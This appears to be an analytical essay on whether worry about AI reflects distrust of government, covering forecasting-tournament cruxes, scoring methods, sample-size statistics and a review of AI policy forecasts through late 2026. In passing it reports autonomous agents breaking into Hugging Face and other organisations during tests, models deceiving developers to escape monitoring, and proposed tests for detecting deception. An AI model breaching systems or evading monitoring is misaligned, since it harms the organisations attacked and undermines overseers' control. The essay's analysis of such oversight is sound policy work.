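The participant who had left out regulation probably overlooked it, rather than omitting it out of a libertarian distrust of government. When they considered the question, they thought it somewhat likely that at least the US and the EU would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. A critic who finds a model without a term for government should therefore ask its maker how likely government is to fail. An answer of 99% would show pessimism about governance. Leaving the term out is weaker evidence, because the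 maker may have forgotten it.

### What the worried forecasters expected of governments

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates of the risk. Several were about institutions. The table gives each group's median probability that the event would happen by 2030, followed by the concerned group's median estimates of the risk of catastrophe if it did and if it didn't.

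| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Policies from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 65% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| AI regulation (a question that took about an hour) | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| International AI safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
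| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The participants most concerned about AI expected more from governments than the sceptics did on four of the five questions, with a 70-point gap on mandatory testing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who fear AI also believe the government "won't do anything". But the concerned participants expected AI to become powerful sooner, so they expected governments to have more reason to act. They were also recruited through recommendations from Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, and may have been closer to policy work than the average LessWrong reader.

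The testing question shows most clearly that expecting a government to act is different from expecting the action to work. The median concerned participant thought a testing law was very likely and would make no difference to the risk. Someone could hold this view because they expect bad tests, think alignment is too hard for tests to help, or had already assumed the law would pass when estimating the risk. The first reason could reflect distrust of government, but the other two need not.

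The conditional estimates are also hard to interpret. A participant might give a lower risk after a new law because the law would help, or a higher one because only frightening evidence could have persuaded politicians to pass it. Rosenberg and colleagues thought most participants were considering everything they could infer from the event, not only its direct effect. They used participants' other answers to calculate the figures for events that don't happen. The medians in one row of the table can belong to different people.

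None of these questions would have done much to settle the dispute. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer to the regulation question would have reduced their disagreement by about 0.05%. Learning whether governments had adopted Muehlhauser's policies would have increased it by about 7%. The question that would have reduced disagreement most, by about 5%, was whether an evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. With so few participants, the ranking of most questions is uncertain.

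Participants argued about whether governments would respond adequately. Some sceptics said governments usually regulate effectively, or compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to harm. One concerned participant pointed to the near misses of the Cold War and the weak response to climate change, and said regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Both sides relied on a general view of government. The concerned group also had reasons more specific to AI, such as the profits from building more independent systems and the spread of models to less careful companies. In a survey after the project, none of the concerned participants named policy responses as their main disagreement with the sceptics, although some sceptics did name society's response.

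One forecast better fits the stereotype of the gloomy pessimist. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason. The median concerned forecaster gave 4%. Because the question covered costs as well as coordinated decisions, the difference may have more to do with economics than with trust in governments.

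Some pessimists in the project also responded to good news. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates over the two months, and three of those six gave policy responses as the reason. The group had often said that particular policies wouldn't change their minds much, so they seem to have moved more in response to real events than they had predicted. A critic would expect the opposite from people determined to ignore good news about governments. But there was no comparable run of bad news during the project, so we can't tell whether bad news would have moved them even more.

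Quick forecasts can also be unreliable. Concerned participants imagined that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, then estimated the chance of catastrophe. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the groups disagreed about much more than AI, including how political systems behave and whether long theoretical arguments are a good way to predict the future. They suggested studying whether the same differences would appear in other debates. They didn't collect forecasts about unrelated policies, so their results can't separate a general view of government from a view about AI.

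### The Brier score and the signed error

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, and square it. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

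Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who forecasts 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a poor measure of distrust because it doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities were too low or too high. Suppose 35% of a set of government actions happen. A pessimist who gave each action a 20% chance, which is too low, scores 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. An optimist who gave each a 50% chance, which is too high, also scores 0.25.

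The signed error keeps the direction of the mistake:

signed error = average forecast − share of events that happened

The pessimist's error is 20% − 35%, or −15 percentage points, and the optimist's is +15. This works only if "yes" always means that the government did something. A question about whether Congress will *repeal* a safety law would reverse the meaning of a low forecast, so it has to be reworded or put in a separate set.

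Bias and an honest low prior look alike in a single forecast, and measuring the error over many questions also helps distinguish them. If governments act only 20% of the time, a pessimist who puts the chance of action at 20% has no error by this measure.

### Matching AI questions with other questions

The signed error on AI questions can't by itself show where a mistake comes from. A better test would pair each AI question with one that is as similar as possible except for its subject. For example, a US Senate bill that would make AI companies report serious accidents within 72 hours could be paired with a bill that would make chemical companies do the same, if both were at the same stage and faced about as much industry opposition. Matching matters because most bills fail. If the AI bills had only just been introduced and the chemical bills had already passed one chamber, a sensible forecaster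 would give the AI bills lower probabilities even without any distrust of government.

Suppose a pessimist forecasts 20% for every question in the AI set, and 35% of the events happen. The results could then look like this:

| Error on AI questions | Error on matched questions | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| −15 points | −15 points | General distrust |
| −15 points | 0 | A mistake about AI in particular |
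| 0 | −15 points | Distrust that she doesn't apply to AI, or that AI offsets |
| 0 | 0 | No sign of excessive pessimism about government action |

The pattern in the top row has other possible causes. Some people give low probabilities to anything new, regardless of who has to do it. A control set of questions about private organisations, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report on time, would help to detect this. If the pessimist is also 15 points too low on those, she may distrust organisations in general or underestimate how often things happen. She may also have been unlucky, if an unusual year produced far more legislation than anyone could reasonably have expected.

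Comparing pessimists with optimists avoids some of this. If both groups answer the same questions, the outcomes are the same for both, so the difference between their average errors equals the difference between their average forecasts. Suppose pessimists average 20% on both the AI questions and the matched questions, and optimists average 40% on both. The 20-point gap isn't specific to AI. If the groups instead agree on the matched questions but differ by 20 points on AI, a general view of government can't easily explain the gap. A researcher could make this comparison as soon as the forecasts are in, and would need the outcomes only to find out which group was wrong.

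The test can't detect every form of pessimism. Someone who thinks governments will act reasonably but still fall short may forecast new laws well, as the concerned group's 80% for mandatory testing suggests. Testing people who expect governments to act badly would require some questions about how a policy performs after it passes, such as whether an agency issues its guidance on time or completes the inspections a law requires.

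No one can score forecasts of the catastrophe itself, because they concern events that are decades away and would leave no survivors. Questions that close within about two years are best for the test, because most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from them. In a large series of tournaments that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days.

### How many questions would it take?

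A signed error of −15 points sounds large, but chance can produce one. If each event has probability p of happening, independently of the others, the standard error of the share that happen in n questions is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 35% and 20 questions, the standard error is √(0.2275 / 20), or about 11 points. The rough 95% range for the pessimist's error is two standard errors either way, from −36 to +6 points, so she may not have been too pessimistic. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 90 questions.

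Distinguishing general distrust from a mistake about AI is even harder, because it requires comparing two uncertain errors. If the outcomes in the two sets are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large as for one set alone.

| Questions in each set | Standard error for one set | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 points | 15.1 points |
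| 50 | 6.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 91 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 182 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

With 20 questions in each set, an error of −15 on AI and 0 on everything else is only one standard error from no difference, which is far too little evidence to conclude that a forecaster is biased. Even 91 questions in each set would leave some doubt.

These figures assume that every event is equally likely. If half the events had a 10% chance and half had a 60% chance, the average would still be 35%, but the standard error with 20 questions would fall to about 9 points. Having a thousand forecasters answer the same 20 questions would give a very precise estimate of what pessimists think, but there would still be only 20 outcomes to compare it with.

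### Outcomes that depend on each other

Many AI policy questions aren't independent. An election could decide the fate of a dozen federal bills, and one serious accident could push parliaments in several countries to act within a few months. If the average correlation between outcomes is ρ, the formula becomes:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Even a correlation of 0.05 between questions raises the standard error for 20 questions from 11 points to 15. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 23 points, and using 90 questions instead of 20 reduces it only to 22. After a certain point, asking about another bill in the same Congress adds almost no precision. Spreading the questions over different countries, agencies and years would help much more.

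Linked outcomes within a matched pair make the comparison more precise. If a deadlocked Senate blocks both the AI bill and the chemical bill, the pessimist looks less pessimistic on each, but the difference between her two errors hardly changes. Shocks that affect only AI don't cancel like this. For example, an accident involving an AI system would make everyone's AI forecasts look too low at once.

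### Questions that nobody can settle

"Will governments take AI seriously by 2028?" is a useless test question, because a pessimist and an optimist could look at the same law and give opposite answers. Even a carefully written question can be interpreted in different ways. The question about AI systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of sceptics and concerned participants. Yet a LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure what avoiding shutdown required. It might mean only that other copies start up when someone switches one off, or that the AI breaks into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought was much harder. The median forecast was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics, and some of that gap could come from people imagining different feats.

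Vague questions are especially harmful in a test for distrust, because people may fill the gaps with their general view of government. Someone who takes "AI regulation" to mean an unenforceable code of practice might give it an 80% chance, while someone who takes it to mean a licensing agency might give it 20%. A good question specifies the legislature, the deadline and the minimum content of the law. One judge from each camp could then decide the outcomes separately, without seeing the forecasts, and drop any question on which they disagreed.

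It is easy to check whether a bill passes by a certain date, but the pessimist cares more about whether it works. A test made up entirely of easy questions might show that governments act without addressing the more serious concern that their actions fail. Questions about deadlines, staffing and inspections come closer, though an agency could meet every target and still fail to catch a dangerous model.

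### Forecasters who lobby for the result

Many people with strong views about AI policy also try to change it. Suppose a campaigner gives each of a set of AI bills a 20% chance, then spends two years working for them, and 35% pass. Her signed error is −15 points. But if only 20% would have passed without her work, she judged the politicians correctly and underestimated her own influence. She has no error on the matched questions, where she does no lobbying, so the test wrongly suggests that she misjudged how politicians would handle AI.

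One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project described a related problem, which he called the warning paradox. His forecast was low partly because other people's were high, since he expected their worry to lead them to work on the danger. A pessimist's alarm can help make her forecast false, and an optimist's confidence might do the same by persuading people that someone else is already dealing with the problem.

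Campaigners may also have reasons not to say what they think. A low public forecast can attract donations from people who fear the cause is losing, and a high one can persuade a wavering senator that a bill will pass. Collecting forecasts privately and paying people for accuracy would help, though someone who has devoted her career to a bill probably won't change her answer for a small prize.

Researchers could ask forecasters what they are working on and analyse questions about that work separately. Forecasters could also give one probability for the bill with their campaign and another for the bill without it, although only the first could be checked. Questions about countries where a forecaster has no influence are easier to interpret. An American campaigner's forecasts about AI laws in Brazil or South Korea would show what she expects of governments when she can't do much about them,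 but she may know less about those governments and rely more on her general view. Recruiting forecasters from a forum or a campaign would also risk Berkson's bias, in which the way people are selected distorts the correlations between their traits.

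## How have forecasts about AI policy fared?

Nobody has yet run that kind of test on pessimists and optimists, but several made predictions with dates, and by late 2026 governments had done enough to check some of those predictions. A government can pay attention to a danger without passing a law, pass a law without enforcing it, or enforce a law that wouldn't stop a dangerous system. An optimist who predicted attention and a pessimist who predicted inadequate laws can therefore both claim to have been right about the same year.

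### Incidents that people were supposed to forget

Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022), the scenario that Barnett criticised in 2023, predicts that until 2030 officials will be too overwhelmed and badly informed to pass any foundational law, because they will spend their time on scams, cyberattacks and disputes over liability. They rarely discuss misaligned AI, since voters have more immediate complaints. In the 2030s the public demands regulation, and governments pass "random laws" that improve their ratings and achieve almost nothing else. They pass no major legislation even after an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people. Hobbhahn called the story speculative, and in April 2023 he added that many of the events he had put in the 2030s might happen sooner.

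Schubert had objected that people would be much more frightened than Hobbhahn expected. An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, an autonomous agent built on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was far less serious than a thousand deaths, so on Hobbhahn's view people should have forgotten it even faster. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

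The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Four months later, Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, was still campaigning for it, and House Democrats had just elected him to their leadership. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

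Schubert was right about the alarm, but the bill was still in committee in late November. It might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors could easily fix this, but it is the kind of mistake that someone with a technocratic distrust of government would expect.

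Hobbhahn's picture of indifferent voters also looks unrealistic now. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, came close to predicting this. In July 2025 their median answer to *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) was April 2026. Voters and politicians began to take AI's risks seriously after events much smaller than a catastrophe, although Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (2025) had reported warnings that people might not do so until one happened.

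But the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed restricted data centres. Hobbhahn had predicted that other complaints about AI would crowd out misalignment, and voters' anger about electricity bills would fit that prediction quite well.

### Barnett's forecast of deception tests

In November 2023 Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the US would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, regulators might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to make it "drunk" by altering its internal weights and then question it. They might have another model act as a lie detector, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that one would be honest. Barnett didn't claim that any of these methods would meet Habryka's standard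 of catching every deceptive model.

Barnett also set up a question about his forecast on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The question stood at 82% in February 2026, according to a list of prices under Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. This is within Barnett's range, but the question's title mentions only "mechanisms for uncovering AI deception", which a fairly weak law might satisfy.

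Three years without such a law are only weak evidence against Barnett's forecast. If his midpoint of 75% came from an equal chance of a law in each of the eleven years, there would be a 69% chance of seeing no law in the first three. For someone who started at 20%, the chance would be 94%. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore about 0.73, not far from 1. If Barnett kept the same yearly chance for the remaining eight years, his estimate would fall from 75% to about 64%. Since he expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful, he can reasonably say that the early years should count for even less.

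His expectation of steadily stricter rules has been less accurate at the federal level. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, although AI had improved greatly since the order was signed. In December 2025 he went further and signed an order that, according to the State of AI Report, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, with exceptions such as child safety. In 2023, people debated whether governments would ignore AI or regulate it badly, and few imagined that one government would try to stop others from regulating it.

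In 2026 the administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, partly changed course. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes agreements of 5 May under which a government centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the order sets up classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The firm calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release, which seems to overlook the May agreements.

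States and the European Union had meanwhile passed binding laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require the tests Barnett had in mind, but it does make developers report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

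In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Barnett could cite the new powers as the stricter regulation he predicted, and Durland, who worried that action would come late and be watered down, could cite the postponement.

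### What no government would consider

In April 2024, Tabarrok doubted that any government would even consider regulating misalignment, but California's legislature was already considering a bill to do so. SB 1047, introduced that February, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out the largest models and took no account of how people were using them.

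By late 2026 Congress was considering such rules too. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, found support in both parties for proposals to ban superintelligence. Tabarrok's claim was too pessimistic, although none of these federal proposals had become law.

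Tabarrok's broader argument, that organised interests would shape whatever rules did pass, has held up better. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft includes misalignment, which counts against him, but a company that might face such an order has an obvious interest in making it difficult to issue.

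These limits could still be good policy, since a judge might prevent officials from abusing their power. The draft also does little to protect large companies from smaller rivals, because it covers only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act has high financial thresholds as well. In 2024, Kokotajlo feared that campaigners would end up with a "selective pause" that spared the big companies that most needed to pause. So far the main federal bills have targeted the big companies, though lobbyists may have more success once a bill is close to passing.

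### A pessimistic scenario with attentive officials

Kokotajlo's best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, which he published with four co-authors in April 2025, depicts a much more attentive humanity than the one Barnett described. In its scenario, US officials work closely with the leading AI company. In October 2027, a leak reveals that the company's newest system may be misaligned, and the government helps set up a committee to oversee the project. The committee must then decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. The scenario has two endings, and AI kills everyone in the one where the committee decides to keep racing.

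AI 2027 included predictions for 2025, which its authors graded early the next year. They estimated that AI had progressed about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the graded predictions were about what AI could do, and the important ones about government are for 2027, so the grading is little evidence of whether the authors understand officials. The attention officials paid to AI in 2026 shouldn't count against the authors either, because their scenario requires officials to be paying attention.

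### What forecasters expected of Congress

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 5% chance that one would pass before 2026. The think tank RAND asked a similar question through its Forecasting Initiative, counting only binding requirements aimed specifically at AI. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page showed a consensus of 1% with less than four weeks left. No qualifying law passed. A Manifold question on whether the US would try to make it illegal for leading AI companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities also resolved as No.

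These forecasters were right to expect very little from Congress, but some accurate forecasts required no insight into government. In November 2025, Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* gave a 15% chance that federal reporting requirements for AI models would remain in place at the end of the year. Ten months earlier, Trump had revoked the order that created them. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) gave a 0.1% chance in September that the act would contain a long ban on state AI laws, two months after Trump had signed it without one.

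Questions about 2026 are more interesting because people had to react to mixed news. In early January, traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put a 37% chance on the US enacting a federal law or executive order that year that imposed a safety requirement on general-purpose models. That estimate was based on little trading, and it had fallen to 23% a month later.

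In May the White House said it was studying a system for vetting new models. One automated trader on Manifold then raised its estimate of the chance of a federal requirement from 12% to 45%. The order Trump signed in June was voluntary, so it didn't count as a requirement. By late July, the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had fallen to 21%, and no requirement seems to have appeared by late November. People who bought at 45% had mistaken a plan for a rule, roughly the error Durland had warned against in 2023.

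Forecasting crowds also disagree about the longer term. According to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), forecasters that August gave a 35% chance that the US would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. By November this had fallen to 25%. Yet in February 2026, traders on Manifold gave an 82% chance of testing and evaluation requirements by 2028. The questions aren't identical, but differences in wording can't easily explain a 57-point gap. Presenting only one of these figures as the expert view would favor the optimists if it were Manifold's or the pessimists if it were Metaculus'.

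Another prediction shows how vague wording can hide a forecaster's error. The State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an "unconstitutional" order to ban state AI legislation. He issued an order in December 2025, about two months after the report came out, but it sends government lawyers to court and doesn't itself ban anything. People can also argue for years about whether it is unconstitutional. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and in April 2026 traders on Manifold's *SOAI#10* market gave an 82% chance that this one would be marked correct.

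### An order that took effect within hours

The US government's most forceful action on AI in 2026 was its June order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the company received the order on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that evening. A later National Law Review article, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

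An official letter was enough to remove one company's best models within hours, which is strong evidence that a government can take a leading company's product off the market. In 2024, Kokotajlo doubted that a pause would happen, because he thought the corporations were too powerful. A pause, however, would have to cover all the companies and last much longer.

The episode is weaker evidence that officials knew what they were doing. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the one method of bypassing safeguards it had heard about was minor and worked no better than asking other public models. The company had an interest in saying so. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later without ever explaining them. Outsiders can't tell what removed the danger if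 it was real, and if it wasn't, officials withdrew a product from a great many people for no good reason.

The order also shows how a forecast can miss a government's most important action. Five days after it, traders on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* gave a 35% chance of binding federal rules for models of this class by the end of the year. One trader put the chance at 15% to 18%, because an agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take comments, and no agency had begun. The question excluded export-control orders like the one Anthropic had just received by letter, so even a perfect forecast of the formal rules would not have predicted that order.

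### Did pessimists mistake disbelief for inability?

In 2023 SammyDMartin suggested that pessimists had mistaken officials' disbelief in the danger for an inability to act. Capable and incapable governments would both ignore a danger they didn't believe in, so inaction is very weak evidence that a government is incapable. Officials' actions after they accept the warnings are much better evidence.

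Yudkowsky and Soares wrote on the If Anyone Builds It site that by August 2025 governments hadn't come up with anything approaching a serious response. But their policy adviser thought most of Congress didn't believe that companies were building superintelligence, so this inaction is weak evidence of what Congress could do if it did believe that.

By the spring of 2026 the administration had accepted at least one danger, that advanced AI could find and exploit flaws in important software. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly just had calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and leaders of technology companies.

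The order Trump signed twelve days later was weaker. According to Tech Policy Press, it cut the period for early government access from up to 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so the companies hadn't defeated a mandatory scheme at the last minute. Even so, disbelief doesn't explain the change well, because Trump still thought the problem deserved an order and shortened the period after complaints from the people it would inconvenience. In a statement quoted by California Insider, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's acknowledgement of the threat but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

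The pattern was similar after the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September Trump and six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The election gave politicians a strong reason to act, but some began by protecting their committees' work. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take over some of that work. Public choice theory predicts such behaviour even from people who fully accept that AI matters.

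The suggestion still explains some of what happened. Once officials were worried about hacking, they set up tests, signed agreements and pulled two models, so their earlier inaction on that danger wasn't simply due to inability. But it isn't clear that most officials believe in the danger of misalignment even now. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced on 10 November that would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The reviews would look for ways people could misuse the models, for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not for signs of an AI pursuing its own aims.

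The suggestion hasn't been ruled out in the cases pessimists care about most, but only because nobody has been able to test it there. It could also become impossible to refute, because if every failure to act shows that officials weren't really convinced, no amount of inaction can show that they are incapable. To avoid this, researchers would have to find out what officials believe from something other than their votes, such as private interviews or how they prepare for an AI disaster, and then check whether the convinced officials do more than the others.

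### Who was wrong?

| | By late 2026 | Whose forecasts did better |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bills within days of an incident, and AI an election issue | Barnett's and Schubert's |
| Binding law | Laws in the EU, California and New York, but no federal safety law for the most capable models | Optimists' on states and the EU, pessimists' on Congress |
| Enforcement | One abrupt US order, soon lifted; EU fining powers still new | Nobody's clearly |
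| Adequacy | No agreed way to measure it | Depends on the difficulty threshold |

The forecasts that were most clearly wrong about political attention to AI were too pessimistic. Hobbhahn underestimated how much voters would care, and Tabarrok underestimated what legislators would consider. On federal law, the clearest mistake came from traders who were too optimistic and expected the White House's vetting plan to become a requirement. Barnett's forecast runs until 2035 and could still come true, but the federal government's retreat in 2025 counted against the general view behind it.

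The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of mandatory testing by 2030 at 80%, which may also prove too optimistic about Congress. Crowell & Moring think the new Congress could pass legislation, but they call its scope and timing uncertain because one party holds Congress and the other holds the White House.

This record doesn't support libertarian distrust of government very well. Public choice theory led people to expect many rules, often excessive ones, but for three years the federal government passed fewer binding rules on advanced AI than Barnett, or many libertarians, would have predicted. A libertarian can answer that the AI companies were the organised interest and preferred no rules. That is a fair use of the theory, but if the theory can explain both too much regulation and too little, neither result is strong evidence for it.

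None of these results can show that a group of forecasters is biased, because so many of them depend on the same few events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five federal AI laws had a 60% chance of passing under one president and a 5% chance under the other, and that the election was a coin toss. Each law would then have a 32.5% chance before the election. If the laws were independent, all five would fail only 14% of the time, but because they all depend on who wins the election, all five would fail 39% of the time. A forecaster who gave each law a 32.5% chance would look far too optimistic after five failures, even though she had made no mistake.

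If the next Congress passes several AI laws in 2027, each will look like a separate success for the optimists, but the laws may result mainly from a single election in which voters were angry about data centres.
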